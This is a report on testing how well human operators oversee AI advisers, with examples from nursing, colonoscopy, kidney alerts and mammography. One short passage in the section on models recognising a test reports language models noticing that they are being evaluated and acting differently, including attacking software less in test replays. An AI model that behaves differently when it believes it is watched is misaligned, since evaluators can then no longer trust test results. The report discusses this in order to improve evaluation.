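In an invented example, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points between readers, 20 between scans and 40 for the remaining variation. If ten readers each read the same 50 scans, the standard error is 3.7 points. Doubling the number of readers reduces it to 3.3, while doubling the number of scans instead reduces it to 2.8. With the original 50 scans, even an unlimited number of readers could not reduce it below 2.8.

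Simulator tests give less precise results because each scenario takes so long that few can be run. With the same values, ten operators and six scenarios give a standard error of 9.8 points, and doubling the number of operators reduces it only to 9.0. Evaluators with money for more sessions should therefore consider writing new scenarios before recruiting more operators to repeat the old ones.

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials published between January 2023 and June 2026. Of these, 124 randomly assigned individual people to separate groups, 65 used a crossover design and 52 randomised individual decisions. The medians were 89 people per trial and 28 decisions per person. The counts are approximate because an AI tool found and screened the papers. The tool also extracted the data,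 which Wang checked, correcting the recorded design of 95 trials.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

The most important failure may never occur during a test. Suppose operators receive dangerous advice in *n* independent trials and never accept it. If the true rate of acceptance is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

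*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

If there are no acceptances in *n* trials, the upper bound on the acceptance rate is about 3/*n*. Sixty such trials therefore show only that the rate is probably below 5%. Evaluators would need about 300 to show that it is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below one in 1,000. A single acceptance raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or roughly 8% for 60 trials.

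These figures assume that all trials are independent, but trials with the same operator are usually correlated. A careful nurse is likely to catch most errors, and a trusting one may miss several. The usual correction divides the number of trials by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases per operator and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same operator. With 30 operators, ten cases each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 300 trials then count as about 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 1.9%.

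The table uses the same correlation to compare other ways of organising a test in which nobody accepts dangerous advice.

| Operators | Cases each | Total trials | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 77 | 3.9% |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 214 | 1.4% |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 275 | 1.1% |

Giving each of the 30 operators ten times as many cases would not provide ten times as much information, because 30 operators can never count as more than 30/0.1 = 300 independent trials, however many cases they complete. The extra planted errors would also make the operators more suspicious.

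If no operator fails, evaluators also can't estimate the correlation from the test, because there are no differences between operators to measure. They have to choose a value in advance, preferably from earlier tests with more failures. If the true correlation is 0.3, the 30 operators with ten cases each count as only 81 trials, and the bound rises to 3.7%.

The correction accounts for testing the same operators repeatedly, but not for reusing the same errors. If all 30 operators see the same ten dangerous recommendations, the bound applies only to those ten. It may be far too low for a more persuasive error that the evaluators didn't think of.

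The bound is also a share of dangerous recommendations, not of all recommendations. If one in 50 of the AI's recommendations is dangerous and operators accept 1.9% of those, they accept one dangerous recommendation in about every 2,600 they receive. A hospital group that receives 100,000 recommendations a year could therefore accept 38 dangerous ones, even if operators accepted none in the test.

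### Four effects of repeated use

The calculations so far rest on the assumption that an AI has the same effect the hundredth time an operator uses it as the first. In all 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, at least one person used the AI more than once, but only 51 trials (18.6%) examined whether its effect changed with repeated use or persisted after people lost access to it.

Each of the four effects compares what would happen at the same moment if the same operators had different histories with the AI. In an invented example, nurses who have been working for three months make the right decision 80% of the time if they have never used the AI, 86% if they are using it for the first time, 77% if they have used it throughout, and 74% if they used it throughout but have just lost access to it.

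| Effect | Comparison after three months | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Always had the AI, compared with never | 77 − 80 = −3 points |
| Immediate | Using the AI for the first time, compared with never | 86 − 80 = +6 points |
| Habituation | Always had the AI, compared with using it for the first time | 77 − 86 = −9 points |
| Skilling | Just lost the AI, compared with never | 74 − 80 = −6 points |

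The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because the performance of first-time users cancels out:

(always − never) = (first time − never) + (always − first time).

In the example, the AI's effect starts at +6 points and falls by 9 points, to −3, after three months. A one-day simulator test would measure roughly the immediate effect, so the AI would look clearly helpful even though it later does harm. A three-month trial could also miss the harm. If the effect fell steadily from +6 to −3 points, the average over the whole trial would be a gain of 1.5 points.

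The opposite can also happen if an unfamiliar AI slows or confuses operators at first but helps once they have learned how it works.

A negative habituation effect may mean that nurses have stopped questioning wrong advice, or that they have grown tired of alerts and begun to ignore correct advice. Researchers can distinguish these explanations using the over-reliance and under-reliance rates, and Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviews.

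Comparing nurses at the same moment matters because other things change over three months, and patients may become sicker or the ward may lose staff. Suppose the global effect falls from +6 points at the start to −3 after three months, a drop of nine points. If nurses using the AI for the first time after three months still gain six points, the whole drop comes from habituation. If they gain only one point, five points of the drop come from changed circumstances and four from habituation. An evaluator who followed only the nurses who had the AI throughout could not separate these two causes.

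### The stepped double wedge

To estimate all four effects in a two-phase study, evaluators need four groups of operators: one has the AI in both phases, one in neither, one only in the first, and one only in the second. The evaluators then compare the groups during the second phase.

A crossover study has only the last two of these groups. At the start of the second phase in the nursing example, evaluators would compare 86% accuracy for nurses who have just received the AI with 74% for nurses who have just lost it. They would measure a 12-point gain, even though the AI lowers accuracy by three points in continued use.

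Wang and Baiocchi extend the four-group design to more periods. In a stepped wedge trial, which is familiar in medicine, groups start a treatment at different times. Their stepped double wedge adds groups that stop at different times and groups that always or never have the AI. In each period, evaluators can compare people who have just started or stopped with people whose situation has not changed. This shows whether habits form and how quickly.

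This design is less precise than one with separate groups. Five periods require ten schedules, so a study with 20 operators would put two on each. All 20 provide information about the global effect in the first period, but by the fifth, only the two who have always had the AI and the two who have never had it still do. With separate groups, all 20 would provide it in every period. Wang and Baiocchi derive a better division than equal numbers, with the largest group never receiving the AI, but this doesn't eliminate the loss of precision. They suggest that researchers with few participants consider separate groups instead.

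Most simulator tests probably can't practically go beyond the two-phase version with four groups, and even that will detect only large effects. Suppose each group has ten operators and their scores have a standard deviation of ten points. The difference between two groups has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The test would have roughly an even chance of detecting the nine-point habituation effect in the example and would usually miss the three-point overall harm. The first phase must also last long enough for habits to form, which may mean bringing operators back over several weeks.

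Operators can also influence one another. A nurse who has lost faith in the AI may warn colleagues who are about to receive it, which would change the immediate effect the evaluators are trying to measure. When this is likely, Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole sites or groups to each schedule, though that requires many more people. Their method also assumes the AI stays the same during the trial and gives a single recommendation, so it does not directly cover a language model that adapts to its user.

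### Why randomising case by case gives biased answers

The Copenhagen dispatcher trial randomised individual calls, so the same dispatchers received alerts on some calls and not on others. This is convenient because a computer can make the assignment, and it removes differences between operators from the comparison. But if past use of the AI affects how people behave, neither arm measures what the evaluators want to know. The decisions with the AI come from people who have it only some of the time, and the decisions without it come from people who have recently used it.

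Wang and Baiocchi calculate the resulting bias for three simple models of behaviour. In the first, operators become more likely to agree with the AI the more they use it, whether or not it is right. Let *p* be the share of cases with AI advice, *A* the AI's accuracy and β the increase in the probability of agreement that full-time use eventually produces. In a long trial of yes-or-no decisions, the estimated global effect is wrong by

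−(1 − *p*)(2*A* − 1)β.

Suppose the AI advises on half the cases in a trial and is right 90% of the time, and full-time use would raise operators' agreement with it by 20 percentage points. Operators in the trial develop only half the reliance they would in full-time use, so the trial understates the AI's effect on accuracy by 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.2 = 0.08, or eight percentage points.

In this model, greater reliance improves accuracy because the AI is usually right and operators have no special ability to spot its errors. Real operators may begin with that ability and lose it, which would make the habituation effect negative. The bias could then reverse and hide harm.

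In the second model, operators trust the AI less each time they see it make a mistake. Randomising case by case exposes them to fewer mistakes than full-time use would, so the trial overstates the AI's benefit. In the third model, operators gradually learn when to trust the AI, and the trial understates the benefit because they get less practice. Evaluators therefore cannot correct the result without knowing which kind of change is taking place.

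A biased design can be the better choice with few operators, because its estimates vary less by chance. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of the first model, the stepped double wedge had a smaller total error than the biased design only with more than about 175 operators when β was 0.2, and more than about 833 when β was 0.1. A developer with 30 operators might reasonably randomise case by case to learn whether an AI helps at all, but should not use the result to predict the effect of full-time use. Randomising case by case also provides no straightforward way to estimate the immediate, habituation or skilling effects without further assumptions.

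### Loss of skill in Polish colonoscopy clinics

All three models leave out the possibility that operators become worse at working alone. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that this may happen. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The AI was on some days and off on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

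The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the AI arrived, when doctors were still getting used to it. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
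|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the AI caused the whole fall, this is a negative skilling effect. The table also shows that the AI's apparent benefit depends on the comparison arm. The AI seems to raise detection by 2.9 points when compared with unaided examinations in the same months, but detection with the AI is 3.1 points lower than in unaided examinations before it arrived. The latter difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of such systems because doctors in the comparison arm had also been using AI.

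However, the study was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. Budzyń and colleagues say the number rose mainly because Poland suspended its national screening programme, which freed the clinics to examine more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may therefore have been doing diagnostic examinations instead of screening ones, and their total workload may have risen much less than the number of colonoscopies in the study. But the change could have brought in different patients.

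The researchers still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which might have shown whether the doctors were hurrying. The largest falls were at the two clinics with the highest initial detection rates, so part of the fall could be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

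Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Doctors who had come to expect the AI's marks might search less carefully on days without them. That would harm patients on those days as much as a loss of skill would, but it might be easier to reverse. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that such a shift of attention is not necessarily harmful, because doctors may put the effort into other parts of the examination. They recommend tracking performance with and without the AI separately. In their reply to the letters, the study's researchers call their work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for rigorous trials.

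A longer study suggests otherwise. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial, describes research by Okumura and colleagues that followed doctors for three years and used more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Unaided detection did not decline after the AI was introduced, and doctors who already had high detection rates improved. This is reassuring about lasting loss of skill, but the research was done at a single centre, and the team included developers of the system.

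Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. In Poland, clinics without the AI would have faced the same suspension of screening in the same months. If their detection rates had also fallen by six points, the AI would be an unlikely cause. If those rates had stayed at 28%, the case for a loss of skill would be much stronger.

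## What a passed test cannot establish

Suppose a hospital tests an AI dosing adviser on 30 of its nurses, with realistic patients, planted errors and a fair comparison arm, and the nurses meet every acceptance criterion. The hospital then has good evidence that nurses like these perform well on cases like these with this version of the adviser, and it knows which errors they tended to miss. If it tested two screen designs, it also knows which one led to better decisions. That is probably its safest conclusion, because a simulation that is quieter than a real ward will usually improve the results for both designs.

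The hospital will want to conclude much more, such as that the nurses will still catch the adviser's errors in two years and that patients will do better. A small test cannot rule out rare failures, and a short one cannot show whether nurses lose skill over time. Even a much larger and longer test would still differ from real work on the ward.

### Situations nobody scripted

Scenario writers can include only the events they think of, and a simulator can simulate only what its model covers. Morey and colleagues accept that no test before release can cover the full variety of real situations, and conclude that evaluations should help people recognise and recover from unexpected failures. Evaluators can test for this ability by asking an outsider to write one scenario and keep it secret from the designers and the rest of the test team. They can then score whether the nurses noticed that something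 was wrong and turned to other information, even if the nurses never found the exact cause.

A silent trial can be used to estimate roughly how much the scenarios leave out. Suppose staff sort 2,000 live cases by kind of difficulty, and 40 kinds turn up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that the next case will be of a new kind at about 40/2,000, or 2%. On a ward that receives 50 recommendations a day, that is about one new kind of case every day. The estimate depends on how finely the staff sort the cases, and it does not measure how dangerous the new kinds will be. It also assumes that next year's patients will resemble this year's.

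### Being watched

People who know that evaluators are recording them may check the AI's advice more carefully than usual, which would inflate the test results. Evans and colleagues' radiologists missed fewer cancers in a test session than in their normal work. But *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) reported that nine experienced radiologists read mammograms better in the clinic than when they reread them for the study, perhaps because a mistake in the clinic could harm a patient. The two teams chose their cases differently, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but evaluators can't correct for observation by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

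A better check is to use computer logs to compare how long nurses take to accept a dose, and how often they open the patient's chart first, in the simulator and on the ward. If they opened the chart before 80% of acceptances in the test but only 30% on the ward, the hospital should stop relying on the error-detection rate from the test. Similar percentages would not show that the rate still applies, because a nurse can open a chart without reading it.

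### Fear, fatigue and pressure from managers

A nurse who overrides the AI and turns out to be wrong may have to explain the decision to a manager, while a nurse who follows it can cite its advice. In a simulator, nurses have little to fear from either choice, so a test may underestimate how often they will follow advice they doubt.

A simulation may also leave out what happens after each decision. In the Imperial College simulation reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians made treatment decisions for the next hour only and then moved on to another patient. On a real unit, they would see the effects of one dose before choosing the next. This could help them discover an AI's mistake, but small errors could also accumulate if each hourly dose was slightly too high and none looked alarming by itself. The researchers acknowledge that intensive-care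 physicians usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the nurse adjust the dose to reach it. They also acknowledge that the simulation did not let physicians change other treatments, such as sedation or antibiotics.

After an AI system passes its test, the organisation may change the conditions it was tested under. Morey and colleagues imagine a nuclear control room whose owner has sharply cut staffing because an AI now sorts the alarms. The AI mislabels a slow fall in coolant pressure as harmless, and the remaining engineer has to wait for help. A test with the original crew would provide little evidence of how the smaller crew would handle such an error.

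Evaluators can reduce these gaps by running some sessions at the end of real night shifts, having operators complete the paperwork an override creates, and using the smallest crew managers plan to employ. They cannot ethically make a nurse believe that a real patient is dying, so some gap will always remain.

### Changed data and deliberate attack

The advice can change while the operators and their instructions stay the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial AI that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. For cancers that came to light between screenings, the figure was about 45% with both versions. Some screening programmes use the score to decide whether one or two radiologists read a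 mammogram, so the update would change which women get a second reader. The change looks like an improvement, but a test of radiologists with the old version no longer describes the system exactly.

Changes in the incoming data can have similar effects, for example when a laboratory buys a new analyser or the hospital starts to admit sicker patients. Rerunning the standalone test after each change takes little effort and will show whether the AI has become more or less accurate. If the AI now makes different kinds of mistakes, the hospital needs to test the nurses again too.

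An adversary can do more harm than an unlucky change, because an adversary can choose the error. Suppose evaluators plant 20 kinds of error, and operators catch 93% of the errors of each kind except one, for which they catch only 30%. If all 20 kinds are equally common, operators miss about 10% of errors overall. But an adversary who discovers the exception and causes only that kind of error will get 70% of them past the operators. Evaluators should therefore report the worst result as well as the average when somebody has a motive to deceive the system, as in military targeting or fraud detection. They should also have a separate team search for errors that operators miss.

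### Models that recognise a test

Some advanced language models write during a task that they think they are being tested. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute replayed a test in which a model had attacked a real software project. Newer models attacked less but wrote more often that they were in a test, which makes it harder to know how they would behave outside one. Cyberattack tests are only indirect evidence about a model that advises nurses, but such a model might give more careful advice about an obviously fictitious patient than about a real one.

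The simulation may have to be realistic for the model as well as for the operators. A nurse who has agreed to play along might accept a patient called "Test Patient 4", with perfectly round laboratory values and no medical history, but the same record could reveal the test to the model, which might then give different advice. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the model's advice in the simulator with its advice on similar real patients in a silent trial. A simple program that calculates a risk from ten laboratory values does not present this problem, because it has no information about where the values came from.

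### Work that changes around the tool

A more faithful replica would narrow most of these gaps. It would not help evaluators who are copying the wrong workplace. The ward they copy is the one that exists before the AI arrives, and the AI will change it. David Woods, who later worked on the Ohio State nursing experiment, and Sidney Dekker described this difficulty in 2000 and called it the "envisioned world problem". Miller and Feigh (2019), in *Addressing the envisioned world problem*, set out its four parts, which the dosing adviser can illustrate:

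- **Plurality.** People can imagine several different futures for the ward. Nurses might use the time they save to talk to patients, or managers might give each nurse more patients.
- **Underspecification.** Each of these pictures leaves out most of the work. A plan may state that the nurse reviews every dose, without settling who does so when the nurse is at lunch.
- **Lack of grounding.** The plan may conflict with what research has already shown about how people work with such tools.
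- **Overconfidence.** The tool's advocates expect it to have the effects they predicted and no others.

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (2002), Dekker and Woods criticise the common practice of designing automation by listing what people and machines each do better and dividing the tasks accordingly. They argue that this fails because automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines.

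A good test result may not last if operators come to rely on the AI and check less carefully. Suppose two nurses check each prescription independently, and each catches 90% of the wrong doses. Then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the wrong doses reach patients. The hospital replaces the second nurse with an AI that catches 95%. If the first nurse works as before, only 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%, get through, and a test in the first week might well show the improvement. But if the nurse comes to treat the AI as the main check and catches only 60%, the share rises to 0.4 × 0.05, or 2%. That is twice as many as with two nurses, even though the AI catches more errors than the nurse it replaced. These figures assume that the nurse and the AI miss errors independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, even more wrong doses reach patients.

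Operators also change how they use a tool, often by inventing ways around its faults. Miller and Feigh cite research on electronic medical records, which took clinicians longer to fill in and interfered with their face-to-face conversations with patients. Some operators refuse a new tool. Air traffic controllers rejected electronic versions of the paper strips on which they track flights, and astronauts made only limited use of electronic checklists. Miller and Feigh mention a project to automate air traffic control that ran for 14 years and cost $5 billion without going into service. They blame its narrow focus on technology and the lack of a clear idea of what the future work would involve, although a project of that size can fail for many reasons.

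Their remedy is for designers to first establish which constraints on today's work will still apply and which new ones will appear, then build prototypes of both the tool and the future workplace. Miller and Feigh applied this to software for supporting spacewalks. On a mission to Mars, the crew will have to wait minutes for a message from Earth, whatever software they use, so evaluators can build that delay into a simulation today. Physical constraints like this are much easier to predict than changes in how people behave, such as nurses starting to treat the AI as a second colleague.

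A hospital can partly account for changes in nurses' routine by letting them use the adviser for several days in a simulated ward and rearrange their work as they like. It can then repeat the test with the new routine. It can also send observers to the real ward a few months after release and rebuild the simulation around what they find. The second approach is more reliable, but patients are already exposed to the new routine by then.

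### Kidney alerts in six American hospitals

Even if operators behave exactly as they did in the test, their decisions may not help anybody. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, has no symptoms of its own, and doctors often overlook it. Many hospitals introduced automatic alerts, reasonably assuming that doctors would treat the injury better if they knew about it. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption on 6,030 patients in six hospitals of the Yale New Haven system.

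The alert used a fixed rule instead of AI. It appeared when a doctor or other prescriber opened the record of a patient whose creatinine, a waste product in the blood, had risen by a set amount. For half the patients, chosen at random, the computer logged the alert without showing it. Because the rule was also the medical definition of the injury, the alert was almost always right. Laboratory errors caused false alerts for only 11 patients.

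The alerts changed what doctors did a little. Doctors recorded the injury for 70.0% of patients with the alert and 63.0% of those without, and they ordered slightly more intravenous fluids and urine tests. Patients with the alert did no better than those without it. Within 14 days, 21.3% of those with the alert had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe injury, compared with 20.9% of those without.

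In the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with the alert died, compared with 8.6% of patients without it. The death rate in those hospitals had also been 8.6% two years before the trial, so an unusually lucky control group is unlikely to explain the difference. An outside safety board reviewed the trial four times while it was running, but it did not analyze the hospitals separately.

Wilson and colleagues looked for a cause of the deaths but did not find one. The extra fluids did not explain them, and neither did the number of other alerts doctors received or the kind of staff who saw the alerts. The researchers suggest that the alerts may have distracted doctors from more important care or led them to do something unnecessary for fear of legal trouble. Larger teaching hospitals may have safeguards that catch such mistakes. The researchers formed the teaching and non-teaching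 groups after seeing the data, and the non-teaching group had only 765 patients, so they rightly describe the finding as a hypothesis and warn against blaming the lack of teaching.

A simulator test would probably have missed all of this. Its evaluators would have scored doctors on whether they noticed the injury and ordered the recommended tests, and the alert would have passed. A simulated patient gets better or worse according to rules the evaluators wrote, so the simulation cannot show whether the recommended care works. A test at one of the four teaching hospitals would also have given no warning about the two non-teaching hospitals.

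*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found an even wider gap between changes in care and changes in outcomes at a hospital in Nanjing. The alert sent general treatment advice to doctors' phones. With it, 82.6% of patients received new intravenous fluids and 36.2% had a urine test, compared with 61.8% and 13.0% without it. The alert also halved the use of a group of painkillers that can damage the kidneys. Kidney function and deaths did not differ significantly. The researchers excluded more than half of the randomised patients from the analysis because the software had included many unsuitable ones, so the trial's results are less reliable than its size suggests.

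Studies with weaker designs had reported more hopeful results. Li and colleagues count ten earlier studies without randomisation, seven of which reported better outcomes for patients. The three earlier randomised trials were less favourable. One of the non-randomised studies, which Wilson and colleagues discuss, compared death rates among 64,512 patients before and after a hospital system introduced its software. The rate fell from 10.2% to 9.4%, but other improvements in care over the same period could have caused the fall. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a meta-analysis, concludes that the alerts probably do not reduce deaths by as much as 10% and links them to more dialysis.

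### Mammography in the laboratory and in service

Breast screening offers a more encouraging comparison. Fourteen American radiologists each read 240 mammograms in a laboratory, once with and once without an early version of Transpara, an AI that marks suspicious areas and scores each examination. MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish screening programme, used a later version. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) reports the trial's final results, from almost 106,000 women.

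| | Laboratory | MASAI trial |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations with cancer | 42% | Under 1% |
| Without AI | One radiologist | Two radiologists |
| With AI | One radiologist | One or two, depending on the AI's score |
| Cancers found, without and with AI | 83% and 86% | 73.8% and 80.5% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared, without and with AI | 77% and 79% | 98.5% and 98.5% |
| Effect on radiologists' work | No time saved per examination | 44% less reading |

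The laboratory study correctly predicted that radiologists would find more cancers with the AI, but its other figures were a poor guide to screening. With the AI, the laboratory radiologists wrongly flagged 21% of the women without cancer. At that rate, 1,000 healthy women would have 210 false alarms, compared with about 15 at MASAI's rate. The laboratory rate was so high partly because the researchers deliberately included 40 healthy women whose mammograms had already caused false alarms. They also told the radiologists that cancer would be unusually common. This design makes it more efficient to compare two reading methods but distorts the rates themselves. HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography* describes a newer laboratory study that took a similar approach, with cancer in half of its 150 women.

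The most instructive difference is in the work saved. The laboratory radiologists took 146 seconds per examination without the AI and 149 with it, which gave no reason to expect the AI to save time. In Sweden the saving came from reorganising the work so that the AI's score determined which mammograms needed a second reader, and most did not. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that reading fell by 44% and detected cancers rose by 29%. An experiment that kept the old way of working could not have revealed this benefit or any harm from a new routine.

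Finding more cancers at screening is not necessarily an advantage, because some might never have caused harm. MASAI therefore mainly measured interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if its interval cancer rate was at most 20% higher, a ratio of 1.20, and the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening was acceptable by this standard, but not that it reduced interval cancers.

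Detection was also higher with AI in routine use. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, while about the same share of women had to return for further tests. In Denmark's programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced. Neither comparison was randomised, so the women may have differed in other ways, but the agreement with MASAI makes it less likely that the Swedish result depended on one region's radiologists.

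Such comparisons are rare. *Augmentation or erosion?* finds that the evidence that AI helps clinicians is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials. F. Perry Wilson, who led the kidney-alert trial, told Medical Xpress that most hospitals "wouldn't systematically test these things" (*Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks*, 2021). Laboratory and field results for the same version of a system, used by similar people in the same way, are rarer still. The mammography studies differ in all three respects. For reactor accidents and battles, a matching field result may never exist. Nobody can therefore give a general rule for converting a simulator score into expected performance at work.

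### Whether a passed test lends false authority

Some critics of human oversight would see a passed test as a danger in itself. Wilson, Swana and colleagues argue in *Humanwashing* (2026) that the phrase "human in the loop" makes AI systems sound safe without any evidence that the human improves the decisions. Companies and public bodies also have a legal reason to add a human reviewer, because some rights under European data protection law apply only when a decision is based solely on automated processing. Even an ineffective reviewer can take those rights away. *Humanwashing* quotes the scholar Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that oversight policies allow agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm.

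A passed test could make it easier for a hospital to blame a nurse for an overdose. The hospital could previously say only that a nurse reviews each dose, but now it can say that scientists have validated the nurse as a safeguard. If a patient receives an overdose, it can say the nurse missed an error that most nurses caught in the simulator. Few people will read far enough into the test report to learn that the simulated errors were obvious or that the nurses were well rested.

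Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a person in front of a military AI system creates "a false sense of security". Sometimes the person makes things worse. The US Navy, for example, tells F/A-18 pilots to keep both hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers, because the flight computer is more reliable and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

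Although these arguments are good reasons not to assume that oversight works, they are weak grounds for leaving it untested. Hospitals and armed forces will assign people to check AI whether or not anyone has tested how well they do it, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of some systems. Without a test, there is no evidence that these people protect anybody. A test can also show that they don't, as it largely did for the nursing students at Ohio State. Morey and colleagues report that organisations under pressure to adopt an impressive AI have used such tests to decide whether to accept it, reject it or invest in it further. *Humanwashing* itself urges readers to ask what effect the human has on the decision and whether any work demonstrates that effect.

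The objection still applies to the way people report the results. The phrase "validated with nurses" invites the misuse that the critics fear. A specific statement is much harder to misuse, such as that with version 3.1 on a simulated day shift, 28 of 30 nurses caught a tenfold overdose and 14 of 30 caught a missing warning about kidney failure. Such a statement also makes it harder to shift the blame to nurses. If more than half of them missed an error in the test, the hospital knew about the weakness when it released the system and can hardly hold one nurse responsible for missing the same error on the ward.

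## Using the results to redesign the system and train model and operators

If 16 of 30 nurses fail to notice that a dosing adviser has given no warning about kidney failure, the developer could retrain the model to give the warning, move the kidney results next to the dose or add a step to the procedure. The hospital could also train its nurses. Each of these changes costs money and may achieve nothing if it addresses the wrong cause.

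### Tracing a failure to its cause

A nurse who never opened the kidney results needs different help from one who opened them and gave the dose anyway. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, show how evaluators can tell such cases apart. They had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 11 students followed it. The computer logged which readings each student opened. As soon as a student had decided, the simulation stopped, and the researchers asked what the aid had recommended, which readings the student had checked and what those readings showed.

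Six of the 11 students had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them seemed to have looked at the readings without taking them in. The fifth apparently saw that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Putting the readings on the main screen might have helped the six, but probably not the others. Eleven people are too few to show how common each kind of mistake is, but the method takes little enough effort to use in any simulator test.

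Evaluators have to plan these questions before the test. In its guide for reviewing human factors in reactor designs, the NRC asks applicants to label every measure in advance as pass/fail, which determines whether the design is acceptable, or diagnostic, which helps explain errors. For the dosing adviser, diagnostic evidence might point to any of five causes.

| Suspected cause | Evidence that points to it | How to check |
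|---|---|---|
| Model | Its advice is also wrong for similar real patients | Run the logged data through the model again with nobody using it |
| Display | Nurses searched for the kidney results, or opened them and misread them | Show other nurses the same patient with the results beside the dose |
| Procedure | Nurses followed every written step and still missed the problem | Walk through the steps on paper with the patient's record |
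| Workload | Most of the misses came in busy runs | Repeat the scenario with fewer patients |
| Training | Nurses cannot say when the adviser tends to fail | Teach some nurses about its weaknesses and compare them with others |

The checks need nurses who have not seen the scenario. If the adviser is a chatbot, evaluators should run it once with what the nurse typed and once with the full record. If only the full record produces good advice, the problem is in the conversation, as it was for many of the British adults who consulted chatbots about medical scenarios.

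A nurse may also recognise the danger but believe that only a doctor may override the adviser. In their framework for automation bias, Kahn and colleagues therefore treat the organisation as a source of the problem, alongside the user and the technical design. Causes can also combine. If nurses miss the kidney results only when the results are two clicks away and the ward is busy, fixing either problem might be enough, so there is little point in arguing about which caused the error.

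### Recording, ranking and closing discrepancies

Nuclear engineers record a problem as a "human engineering discrepancy" whenever crews fall short of a performance criterion in the validation test, or an earlier check finds that the interface breaks a design guideline or lacks information operators need.

The NRC wants the developer to identify which tasks and plant systems each discrepancy affects, and whether several small ones add up to a serious problem. It also wants the developer to check whether a discrepancy is a sign of a wider problem. For example, if several controls have the wrong labels, it may be worth checking all the labels. By the same reasoning, a missing warning about kidney failure is a reason to check the adviser's warnings about liver and heart failure.

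The developer must then correct any discrepancy that has direct safety consequences, including every failure of a pass/fail criterion. If the possible effect on safety is less severe, it must correct the discrepancy or justify leaving it. The developer should plan the fixes together, because two sensible changes to the same screen may conflict. It normally tests each fix with the method that revealed the problem and checks that the fix has not created a new one. If many fixes have changed the interface substantially, the final version may need another validation test.

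NRC inspectors visited Westinghouse, the designer of the AP1000 reactor, in October 2016, when this process was partly complete. According to *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection of Westinghouse Electric Company Report Number 99900404/2016-206* (2016), crews had failed the pass/fail criteria in at least one trial of five scenarios, including a plant start-up. The inspectors considered the validation test a success because it had exposed these problems. But they would not accept the conclusion that operators could run the plant safely until Westinghouse had made the corrections and passed the retests.

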